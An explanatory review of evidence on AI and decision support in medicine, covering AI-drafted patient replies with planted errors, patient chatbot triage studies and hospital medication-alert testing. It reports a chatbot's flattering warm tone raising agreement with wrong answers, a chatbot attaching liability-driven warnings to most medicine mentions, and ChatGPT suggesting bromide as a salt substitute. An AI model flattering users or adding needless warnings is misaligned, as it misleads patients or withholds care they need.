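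Cırıl and colleagues report that the share of all cases in which physicians wanted a CT rose from 8% to 27%. This exaggerates the change, because physicians who first answered "yes, pneumothorax" were counted as not wanting a CT, whether or not they would have ordered one. The physicians also gave contradictory answers to the two questions in 30% of cases. The 62% figure is more reliable because it is based on cases where the physician had first said there was no pneumothorax.

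The researchers left out every X-ray that the AI misread, so the study did not test how physicians respond when it is wrong. An AI used as a second reader, as the paper's title recommends, could miss a real pneumothorax and reassure a physician who was about to order a scan.

Patients seem to prefer that doctors judge a case before seeing the AI's advice. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), people who read about fictitious consultations were wary of a doctor who used diagnostic AI, but not if the doctor had first reached an independent judgement. Many thought this order would protect the decision from the AI's mistakes. The vets' results only partly support this view, because the same order also prevents the AI from correcting some of the clinician's mistakes.

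### Making people think first

Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's is one form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people at the moment of decision so that they reason instead of accepting the first plausible answer. Medicine already used it in checklists and in pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice, and most later work on the subject starts from that paper's experiment.

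In one experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to do one of three things first: make their own choice, which they could then revise; click a button; or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

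| Help | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found it across all meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| AI suggestion behind an obstacle | 27% | 57% |

The obstacles more than tripled the share of people who got the right answer when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but people still did far worse on those meals than they would have without the AI. The effects of the three obstacles did not differ significantly, so committing to an answer had no clear advantage over waiting half a minute.

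Across all meals, the obstacles made almost no difference to accuracy, because they helped people when the AI's suggestion was wrong but hurt them when it was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that people were right about 72% of the time when a correct suggestion appeared at once, and about 67% of the time when it came behind an obstacle. On these rough figures, the obstacles would leave overall accuracy unchanged if about a fifth of suggestions were wrong. If 5% were wrong, they would lower it by about four points.

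Users seem to mind the interventions less than is usually suggested. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Buçinca recalls that participants disliked them. In the data, participants rated the system as more complex with the interventions (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but they were only slightly less willing to use it often (3.62 against 3.78), and that difference could be chance. The more people liked and trusted a version of the system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong, so a hospital that chooses software by user satisfaction may be choosing the version that lets more errors through.

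The obstacles also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking found both the ingredient and its best replacement 11% of the time with the obstacles, up from 2% without them. Other people's accuracy went from 3% to 6%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient, the easier part.

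Later tests have had mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, on finding shortest paths and on correcting spelling and grammar, in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when given only part of an explanation. But *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which cognitive forcing worsened automation bias or added to doctors' alert fatigue.

Cognitive forcing has a weak record with physicians even without an AI. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) randomised physicians to diagnose a case with or without an exercise meant to counter bias. Those who did the exercise thought it had worked, but they were no more accurate than those who didn't.

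Changing the form of the advice may work better than slowing people down. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. A flag gives the clinician no answer to accept, so they still have to use some judgement.

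### Drafts that go out unless someone changes them

A draft is at the opposite extreme, because the model does the whole job and the clinician only has to approve it. More than 100 US health systems already use generative AI to help with clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Many of these tools work inside the electronic health record and draft replies to messages patients send through a hospital's website or app.

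Joshua Biro and colleagues published the most direct test of such drafts in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. They asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington to handle 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained planted errors:

- a mistake in the name of a medicine
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
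- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error in the AI drafts, and that on average a physician missed two thirds of the errors. Fifteen missed the error involving ketoacidosis, and only one physician corrected all four drafts that contained errors. Yet 75% of the participants said afterwards that the drafts were safe to use, 90% said they trusted them and 95% found them helpful.

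Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four others edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that monitors its drafting tool by counting edits would mistake those edits for careful review.

The errors in the blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts are especially hard to catch from the drafts alone. A draft that mistakes ketoacidosis for a stomach bug can still give sound advice for a stomach bug. The physician can catch the error only by reading the patient's message closely enough to form a separate opinion, and has much less reason to do that when a reply is already written.

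With 20 participants, the estimate is imprecise. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The experiment also had no group that wrote replies from scratch, so it can't show how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis on their own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing how often physicians submit the AI's wrong diagnosis when they can see it with how often they arrive at the same diagnosis when they can't.

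The miss rate could be higher or lower in real practice. Physicians may read more carefully when a real child is ill. But errors are probably rarer in everyday use than in Biro's study, so attention may lapse more often. More than one in five of the study's drafts was faulty, and Biro and colleagues suspect that even this was rare enough for attention to lapse.

### What clinicians do with drafts in practice

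In live use, clinicians don't use most AI-drafted replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including several from hospitals where GPT-4 drafts appeared in clinicians' real inboxes. Clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts in one pilot and an average of 20% in another. In a third pilot, they used 17.5% at first and 35.8% in a later phase that included nurses. Only 2.6% of the drafts in the third pilot were sent with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low adoption and a near-universal need for edits.

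The live pilots and Biro's experiment measure different things, so their results don't conflict. Biro's physicians had to deal with every draft, whereas a clinician at work can open a blank reply. If clinicians start from only one draft in five, at most 2,000 of every 10,000 drafts can carry an error to a patient, however badly people check them. Low use therefore reduces the number of drafts that can cause harm, but it may not lower the miss rate among the drafts clinicians do use. No one planted errors in the live pilots, so that rate is unknown.

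Discarding a draft doesn't show that a clinician found an error in it, since clinicians complained about tone and irrelevant content as well as accuracy. If discarding drafts protects patients only as long as the drafts are irritating, that protection is temporary. As models get better at writing like the clinician, clinicians will send more drafts, including wrong ones.

In the Dartmouth study *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much editing AI-drafted replies to patients would need. They compared the drafts sentence by sentence with replies that primary care clinicians at a rural health system had written to their patients. Content found only in the clinician's reply counted as an addition, and content found only in the draft counted as a deletion. The best models would have saved the clinician about 25% of the editing.

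That result looks less poor when compared with a human colleague's. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it saved 24%. Clinicians answer the same message so differently that the amount of editing is a poor indicator of whether a draft is wrong. A clinician may heavily edit a safe draft because it is in someone else's style, but need to change only one number to correct a wrong dose.

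Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medicines in 30%, while models with no special adaptation did so in 2% and 5% of their drafts. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman on a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she felt constantly nauseous. The draft told her that the medicine might require some adjustment in diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Like the ketoacidosis draft, this one answered when it should have asked a question, and nothing in its wording would alert a hurried reader to the omission.

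According to Dartmouth's account, physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies themselves. The study did not measure time, and the health system did not allow the models to draft live messages. Others who measured time found little or no saving. Physicians in one pilot in Hu's review spent longer reading and no less time replying, though their replies grew longer. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds a reply at NYU, which reviewing and editing might cancel out. The saving could also be a warning sign, since a physician could easily save 20 seconds by not rereading the patient's message.

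AI-written visit notes have the same default. Software drafts the note from a recording of the consultation, and the draft becomes the record once the clinician signs it. There seems to be no experiment like Biro's in which researchers planted errors in such notes and counted how many clinicians signed them, and the results for messages may not carry over. Clinicians can check a note against their own memory of the visit, which is an independent source, though it may fade by the end of a long clinic. But a wrong allergy in a signed note can stay in the record until another clinician relies on it, whereas the recipient of a bad message may write back to question it.

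### When software decides what anyone sees

Hospitals are also exploring AI that sorts patients' messages by urgency, and *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI in Patient Portal Message Management* notes that its effects on safety and workload remain uncertain. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are urgent, and a filter puts 95 of them in a priority pile and leaves the other five among 9,500 routine ones (invented figures). Those five patients wait, however carefully a nurse reads the priority pile. The students in Skitka's flight simulations made the same kind of omission error, but they had gauges in front of them that showed what the automated aid had left out.

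Such errors are also hard to find afterwards. If a hospital rereads 300 of the routine messages at random, it has about a 15% chance of finding at least one of the five. It would learn more by sending urgent test messages through the filter and seeing where they end up.

The threshold at which software flags a finding can affect whether an expert reports it, especially if the expert sees the AI's rating before reading the image. In the experiment with vets, radiologists could see the AI's percentage for every finding, but the software also put a red triangle beside any finding it rated at least 60% likely. Radiologists who saw the AI's ratings from the start reported 48% of findings rated between 60% and 65%, but only 20% of those rated between 55% and 59%, although the two groups should have been nearly equally likely to be real. The gap was smaller among radiologists who had read the X-ray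 first, who reported 40% and 25%.

### Time pressure

Every remedy that makes clinicians think first takes time, or feels as if it will. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on reducing anchoring, captures the objection in its title. The measured delay varies. The vets took about 190 seconds per X-ray in either order, while Everett's physicians took about a minute and a half longer per case when they followed the instructions and answered first. A compulsory 30-second wait on each of 50 messages would add 25 minutes to a doctor's day.

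Researchers often blame missed errors on workload. Biro and colleagues list burnout among the possible reasons for their results, and *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* (2026) argues that careful checking may not last in fast-paced clinics. Neither measured workload. Lijo's model of a rational reviewer can be used to estimate how large the effect could be. In the earlier example, an escaped error did as much harm as 600 minutes of lost time. If a doctor who is running late values each minute twice as highly, the same harm equals only 300 minutes. With an AI model that is wrong 2% of the time, the doctor then checks for about 45 seconds instead of more than four minutes, and escaped errors rise from about 85 to about 172 per 10,000 outputs.

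The evidence on clinicians is mixed, however. Some research links time pressure to over-reliance, while *SimClinician* (2025) cites work in which physicians under mental strain were more likely to reject an algorithm's advice, sometimes harming the patient. The default could explain both findings, because a hurried person does whatever takes least effort. That means sending a draft that is already finished, but dismissing an alert that asks for a change of plan, as the doctor and the pharmacist did in the Septra case.

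If that is right, a busy shift would make the same clinician ignore correct warnings and approve wrong drafts within the same hour. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. An experiment could give doctors the same wrong advice about the swollen calf, with half seeing it as a ready-made reply and half as a note beside a blank reply. It could then halve the time they have to answer.

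## What goes wrong when patients use the system themselves?

A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace it. For three months he ate sodium bromide instead of table salt. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and he spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the reference range, according to Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*.

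The Septra order passed three professionals, but here the only reviewer was the patient, who acted on the answer at home.

Patients also choose what to tell the system, so the chance of a wrong output depends on them as well as on the model. Hospital software can take much of its information from the record. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients on how urgently to seek care, gives the example of someone who types only "I feel dizzy". This person needs an ambulance if one side of their body is also weak, but may need only a snack if they skipped a meal and soon recovered.

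According to a poll cited there, 32% of US adults used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% (about 13% of all adults) said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), so many users can't simply call their doctor to check.

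### Ten scenarios, with and without a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested whether LLMs help people make such decisions. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two of ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

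Three groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
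| Participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

People with an LLM were worse at naming a relevant condition than people without one. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that at most about 48% of the control group succeeded. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose the level of care, which matters more to a patient's safety. Only 43% of all these choices were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

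The first row overstates the contrast between the models and their users. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models gave longer lists, they had more chances to match. The models working alone also chose the wrong level of care in 44% of cases, so even a participant who followed their advice exactly would often have chosen wrongly.

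### What patients leave out and what they take away

The table shows two drops in how often a relevant condition was named. On average, the three models mentioned one in about 95% of cases when they saw the whole scenario, but in only 69% of conversations with participants. Participants then named one at most half as often as the models had in those conversations.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added more symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could answer.

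The models also made errors. Two gave correct answers at first, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. One recommended a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. In the worst example, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

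The second loss arose because participants had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 39% were relevant, little better than if participants had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

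These figures allow a rough estimate of which loss to fix first. If the models had drawn out every symptom and mentioned a relevant condition 95% of the time, but people had still taken up only half of those suggestions, about 48% of people would have named a relevant condition, which would only have matched the control group. If people had instead taken up every relevant suggestion the models actually made, 69% would have named one.

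In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman argues that the public needs to be taught how to use these tools. Lessons could help people describe their symptoms fully, but choosing between suggested diagnoses takes medical knowledge. Even the trained doctors in Qazi's trial did worse when given flawed advice.

The data come from August to October 2024, and companies have since replaced all three models. Newer models have little room to improve at naming conditions from a complete description, but they could get better at choosing the level of care, asking questions and giving a clear recommendation. When Illingworth put the salt question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the bromide mistake, but their answers had gaps that a reader would not notice.

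Newer models are not necessarily safer in use. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations in four countries of the Global South, where an answer often determines whether someone takes a drug or delays going to hospital. The share of high-risk answers rose with each model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have asked the newer models harder questions, so the rise doesn't show that the models themselves got worse.

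### When a model plays the patient

Recruiting over a thousand people is slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM to play the patient. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment this way. They gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult the same three models in a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. Their scores also failed to show which scenarios would cause real participants trouble, so a tester can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount. In scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher on the level of care, real participants scored only about two to three points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores.

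Simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten runs got the level of care right or all ten got it wrong, so the 300 conversations provided little more information than 30 would have. Ten near-identical patients could easily miss the fault that appeared when two people described the same bleed and got opposite advice.

GPT-4o is an old simulator, but newer work also found a gap between simulated and real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 LLM simulators with 451 people on tasks outside medicine. The simulators were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, which made the tested systems look more successful than they were with people.

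Simulation can still find faults cheaply before anyone is at risk. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a method for testing medical chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India with simulated users based on real conversations. Its developers found and fixed unsafe behaviour, but they say some failures will still reach real users and the fixes need rechecking whenever the underlying model changes. It makes sense to repair a chatbot that fails with a simulated patient, but a pass is weak evidence that people can use it safely.

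### Checking tools and a friendly tone

A patient who doubts an answer can look it up, usually in seconds. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested how well this protects people, using general-knowledge questions instead of medical ones. The 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 gave its answer first and was wrong on three. Participants could open a Google search with one click or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

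The odds of a right answer were nearly eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, after adjusting for other factors. The difference would have been small if people had checked effectively. Checking depended far more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere.

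The number of ordinary web pages people opened did not predict their accuracy either, although those who consulted other AI tools tended to do better. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which online sources conflict or mislead. A search might work better for a question with a settled answer, such as the one about warfarin.

The experiment also varied the chatbot's tone, showing some participants neutral answers and others the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!". When the chatbot was wrong, participants who saw the warm version had about twice the odds of agreeing with it (p = 0.03). Their accuracy on those questions was not significantly lower, perhaps because some people swayed by the warm tone would otherwise have picked a different wrong answer.

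Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth had a significant effect on agreement only when the chatbot was wrong. But the estimated effect was almost as large when it was right (p = 0.057), so warmth may make people more agreeable whatever the answer. Across all the questions, the effect could be due to chance. The two versions were also not very different, since participants rated even the neutral one 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one.

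Designers might be able to use tone to encourage people to check sources instead. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026), 57 people searched for health information with one of two chatbot personas that differed in warmth and formality. The persona affected how often people used the source pages, and some effects depended on how well they understood health information, though the sample was small for such a finding.

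### What an under-triage score measures

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The following month, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published the first independent safety evaluation of it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. They gave the chatbot 60 vignettes, each in 16 variations. NDTV reports that it recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of responses to emergencies. *CARE-Bench* reports that it also recommended too much care in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

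eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reports OpenAI's response that the tool is meant for continuing conversations with follow-up questions. The test allowed no clarifying questions and required a single-letter answer, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much these rules mattered. The paper points out that the 52% comes from only four vignettes, two about asthma attacks and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, each in 16 variations. ChatGPT Health fell short on one of the four in their basic version.

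They then gave the vignettes to six other models. On the four emergencies, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of responses under the original rules. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%, so the rules had not simply made the models look worse. But in every free-text failure, the model advised same-day care, which the scoring counted as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "now". In many answers, the model also told the patient to go to the emergency department if some further sign was present.

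Suppose two people having asthma attacks read the same answer, which says to see a doctor today and to go straight to hospital if they can't finish a sentence. One tests their speech and calls an ambulance, while the other books an afternoon appointment. Testers can't tell from a score based on the text alone how many readers would respond each way, and neither study included any patients.

### What real patients did

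Evidence on what people do after consulting a chatbot is scarce. A 2026 review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found that experiments on self-diagnosis relied largely on what people said they intended to do. Three newer studies followed real patients, but all of these patients were preparing to see a doctor.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots in the Google Health app, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash. One followed a set sequence in which it asked about symptoms and history, explained what to expect at the appointment and suggested questions for the doctor. The other had minimal instructions. Of the respondents who used the structured chatbot, 73.8% felt prepared, compared with 57.0% for the other. Clinicians who did not know the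 study's design rated the structured chatbot's conversations as more comprehensive and rated safety as high for both.

A chatbot that asks for the relevant facts could reduce the first of the two losses in the Oxford study, because patients would no longer have to know which symptoms matter. Of the 5,960 people randomised in the Google study, however, only 802 contributed to the analysis, and just over half of the conversations had a survey response. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with the clinicians', so a satisfied patient may not have had a good conversation.

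In the second study, 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment. In more than half of cases, its suggestions included the diagnosis that doctors later confirmed, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on preset safety grounds, although they corrected or added to as many as six. With only 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. Patients at home also don't have the safeguard of a physician watching.

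The largest study, *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), randomised patients' access to a chatbot before more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital and measured what happened at the appointments. The chatbot attached warnings to most mentions of medicines, including 88% of mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time.

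Only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it. Even so, the offer lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. If the whole effect came from the patients who used the chatbot, using it lowered their chance of a prescription by about 27 points. The changes were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' input.

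Some of this was probably good for patients, since doctors often overprescribe antibiotics. Total spending did not change, and patients with access were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, although that difference could be due to chance. Doctors found the patients who had used the chatbot easier to communicate with, but patients with access were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice.

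Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's caution about medicines to companies' efforts to limit their liability, though a careful doctor might give many of the same warnings. Each warning could be medically correct, so a test that counted wrong answers might not reveal a problem. Any harm would come from patients not getting prescriptions they needed, and the researchers could not tell how often that happened.

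## Why does the same decision-support product protect patients in one hospital and fail in another?

Hospitals rarely run decision-support software exactly as supplied. For medication alerts, most US hospitals connect their electronic health record to another company's drug-knowledge product, which contains rules about doses, allergies and interactions. If a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin, the software can warn about bleeding, but only if the warfarin is in the record and the hospital has left that alert on. Two hospitals with the same product can therefore give their patients very different protection. A test that nearly 3,000 US hospitals took in 2024 measures this difference.

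### The Leapfrog test

The test is part of an annual survey by the Leapfrog Group, a US nonprofit that large employers and other buyers of health care founded in 2000 to press hospitals to become safer. Leapfrog publishes the results. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and the University of Utah designed the test. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) reports that they took almost all the dangerous orders from real cases in which a preventable drug error injured or killed a patient.

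Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) set out the procedure:

1. The hospital downloads 9 to 13 fictitious patients, each with an age, weight, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results. Staff have three hours to enter them in the hospital's own record system or an exact copy of it.
2. The hospital downloads the medication orders, and a second three-hour limit begins.
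3. A clinician who regularly prescribes there enters and signs each order, writes down any warning that appears, and cancels the order.
4. Staff copy these notes into an online form, and a representative of the hospital confirms that they are accurate.
5. The hospital immediately receives a score, which is the percentage of dangerous orders that triggered the right warning or that the system blocked. Drugs that the hospital's system does not offer are left out.

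One typical order is a tenfold overdose of digoxin, a heart drug. Another is a beta-blocker for a patient with asthma, which the drug can make worse.

A pharmacist or software specialist can't stand in for the prescriber during the test. A hospital that shows some staff fewer alerts than others has to test the lowest alert level. Information that the prescriber must click to see doesn't count. Warnings that go straight to a pharmacist don't count either, even in hospitals whose pharmacists catch these errors. Classen and colleagues point out that the original patients were harmed although a pharmacist had reviewed their orders.

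Hospitals record their own results, so one could cheat by reporting a warning for every order. The test therefore includes harmless control orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report warnings on too many of them or run out of time. It disqualifies fewer than 1% of hospitals a year. Each hospital also gets a slightly different set of orders of equal difficulty. Afterwards, Leapfrog tells each hospital which potentially fatal orders its system missed, but not which other orders it missed, because Leapfrog has a limited stock of orders and hospitals could learn the answers. A hospital with a low score therefore has to find most of the faults itself.

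### One product, many hospitals

In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) used the test to compare how Medi-Span, a drug-knowledge product, performed on its own and in the hospitals that had installed it. They tested the product outside any record system, with every alert switched on, using a set of orders that one hospital had received in 2018. It scored 94%. Hospitals using the same product averaged 65.7% that year, with scores ranging from 24.2% to 100%.

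| Danger in the order | Product with factory settings | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is allergic to the drug | 100% | 96.6% |
| Wrong route, such as injection instead of a pill | 50% | 95.3% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 80.6% |
| Daily dose too high | 100% | 80.4% |
| Interaction with another drug | 100% | 78.0% |
| Duplicates another drug | 100% | 75.0% |
| Unsafe with the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
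| Unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |
| All orders | 94% | 65.7% |
| Potentially fatal orders | 100% | 81.2% |

In every one of these categories, including the potentially fatal orders, at least one hospital scored zero and at least one scored 100%.

Most of the lost protection concerned age and diagnosis. Missing data can't explain the 22% for age, since every record contains the patient's age. Hospitals had probably switched these alerts off or never set them up. The age orders in the test all involve older patients, who fill many hospital beds, so these alerts would appear constantly.

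Alerts based on a patient's diagnosis work only if someone has entered it in a form the software can use. Co and colleagues note that most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date, so warnings about drugs that harm a fetus may not appear. Test scores could overstate this protection because staff carefully enter the fictitious patients' diagnoses for the test.

Hospitals did better than the factory settings at stopping orders to give a drug by the wrong route. The manufacturer had not written rules for some unlikely routes, but has since begun adding them. Many hospitals also remove dangerous choices from the ordering screen. Some let doctors order the cancer drug vincristine only as an intravenous injection or infusion, because it can kill if injected into the spinal fluid.

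### What explains the spread

The choice of record system made almost no difference to hospitals' scores. Co and colleagues analyzed results from 2017 to 2019 for 358 hospitals using record systems from four vendors. Average scores for the four vendors fell between 62.6% and 65.9%, while scores among hospitals with the same vendor varied by at least 55 points. In a statistical model that also included hospital size, ownership, location and teaching status, the vendor explained about 0.1% of the variation in scores, and the whole model explained only 3.7%.

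Some of the remaining variation between hospitals is chance, because each hospital is tested on a limited number of orders. Leapfrog Group (2010) reported giving each adult hospital 50. If the 50 orders were chosen at random, the scores of hospitals with identical protection would still vary with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The actual standard deviation was about 15, so this kind of chance would account for roughly a fifth of the variance.

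Local settings are the most likely explanation for much of the remaining difference. A hospital can choose how severe a drug interaction must be to trigger an alert, which drug classes trigger duplicate warnings, and how far a dose can exceed the recommended maximum before an alert appears. If the maximum is 100 mg and a doctor orders 180 mg, a hospital with a threshold of 10% above the maximum would show an alert, but one with a threshold of 100% above it would not. Both hospitals would still show an alert for a tenfold overdose.

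Co and colleagues inferred this explanation from the scores without inspecting the hospitals' settings. Preliminary results from 2024 support it. In one health system, 17 hospitals with the same record system and drug-knowledge product scored between 69% and 93%. In another, 16 hospitals that also shared both products scored between 26% and 89%. These differences show why Leapfrog requires every hospital to take its own test, even when it shares software with others.

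Two of the five authors worked for Wolters Kluwer, which makes Medi-Span and benefits if failures are blamed on configuration instead of the product. The main data are at least seven years old. But an independent team would probably have found a similar gap, because the factory version had an unrealistic advantage. It could show every possible alert without any doctor having to work with them. Co and colleagues give no figure for how many needless alerts it would have produced.

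### Alert fatigue

Switching on every alert could make patients less safe by worsening alert fatigue. In a review of older studies cited in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) notes that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%.

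Many overrides are correct, however, so an override rate doesn't show how many useful alerts doctors miss. The 2025 review describes a large academic hospital whose new system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant, which leaves about four useful alerts and 44 needless ones. A doctor who overrode only the needless alerts would have had a 92% override rate and missed no useful ones, while a doctor who overrode 87% of alerts without reading them would have dismissed 87% of the useful ones. A hospital can't tell these doctors apart unless it knows which alerts were useful.

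The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to show about 12 alerts per admission, 75% fewer than before. If the new version kept all four useful alerts, one alert in three would be useful instead of one in 12.

An alert protects a patient only if it appears and the clinician acts on it, so the share of dangerous orders stopped is the share flagged multiplied by the share of alerts heeded. The software flagged 94% of dangerous orders under the factory settings but only 65.7% at an average hospital. Suppose, using invented rates, that staff heeded 20% of alerts under the factory settings and 35% at the average hospital because they saw fewer. The software would then stop 19% of dangerous orders under the factory settings and 23% at the average hospital. The average hospital would do better whenever its staff heeded alerts more than about 1.4 times as often.

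The Leapfrog test can't show whether that is so, because it measures only whether a warning appears. The prescriber knows it is a test and cancels every order afterwards, whatever the screen shows. A coloured flag at the side of the screen earns the same credit as a pop-up that interrupts the doctor. In the Septra case, the doctor clicked out of an overdose alert that would have earned full credit.

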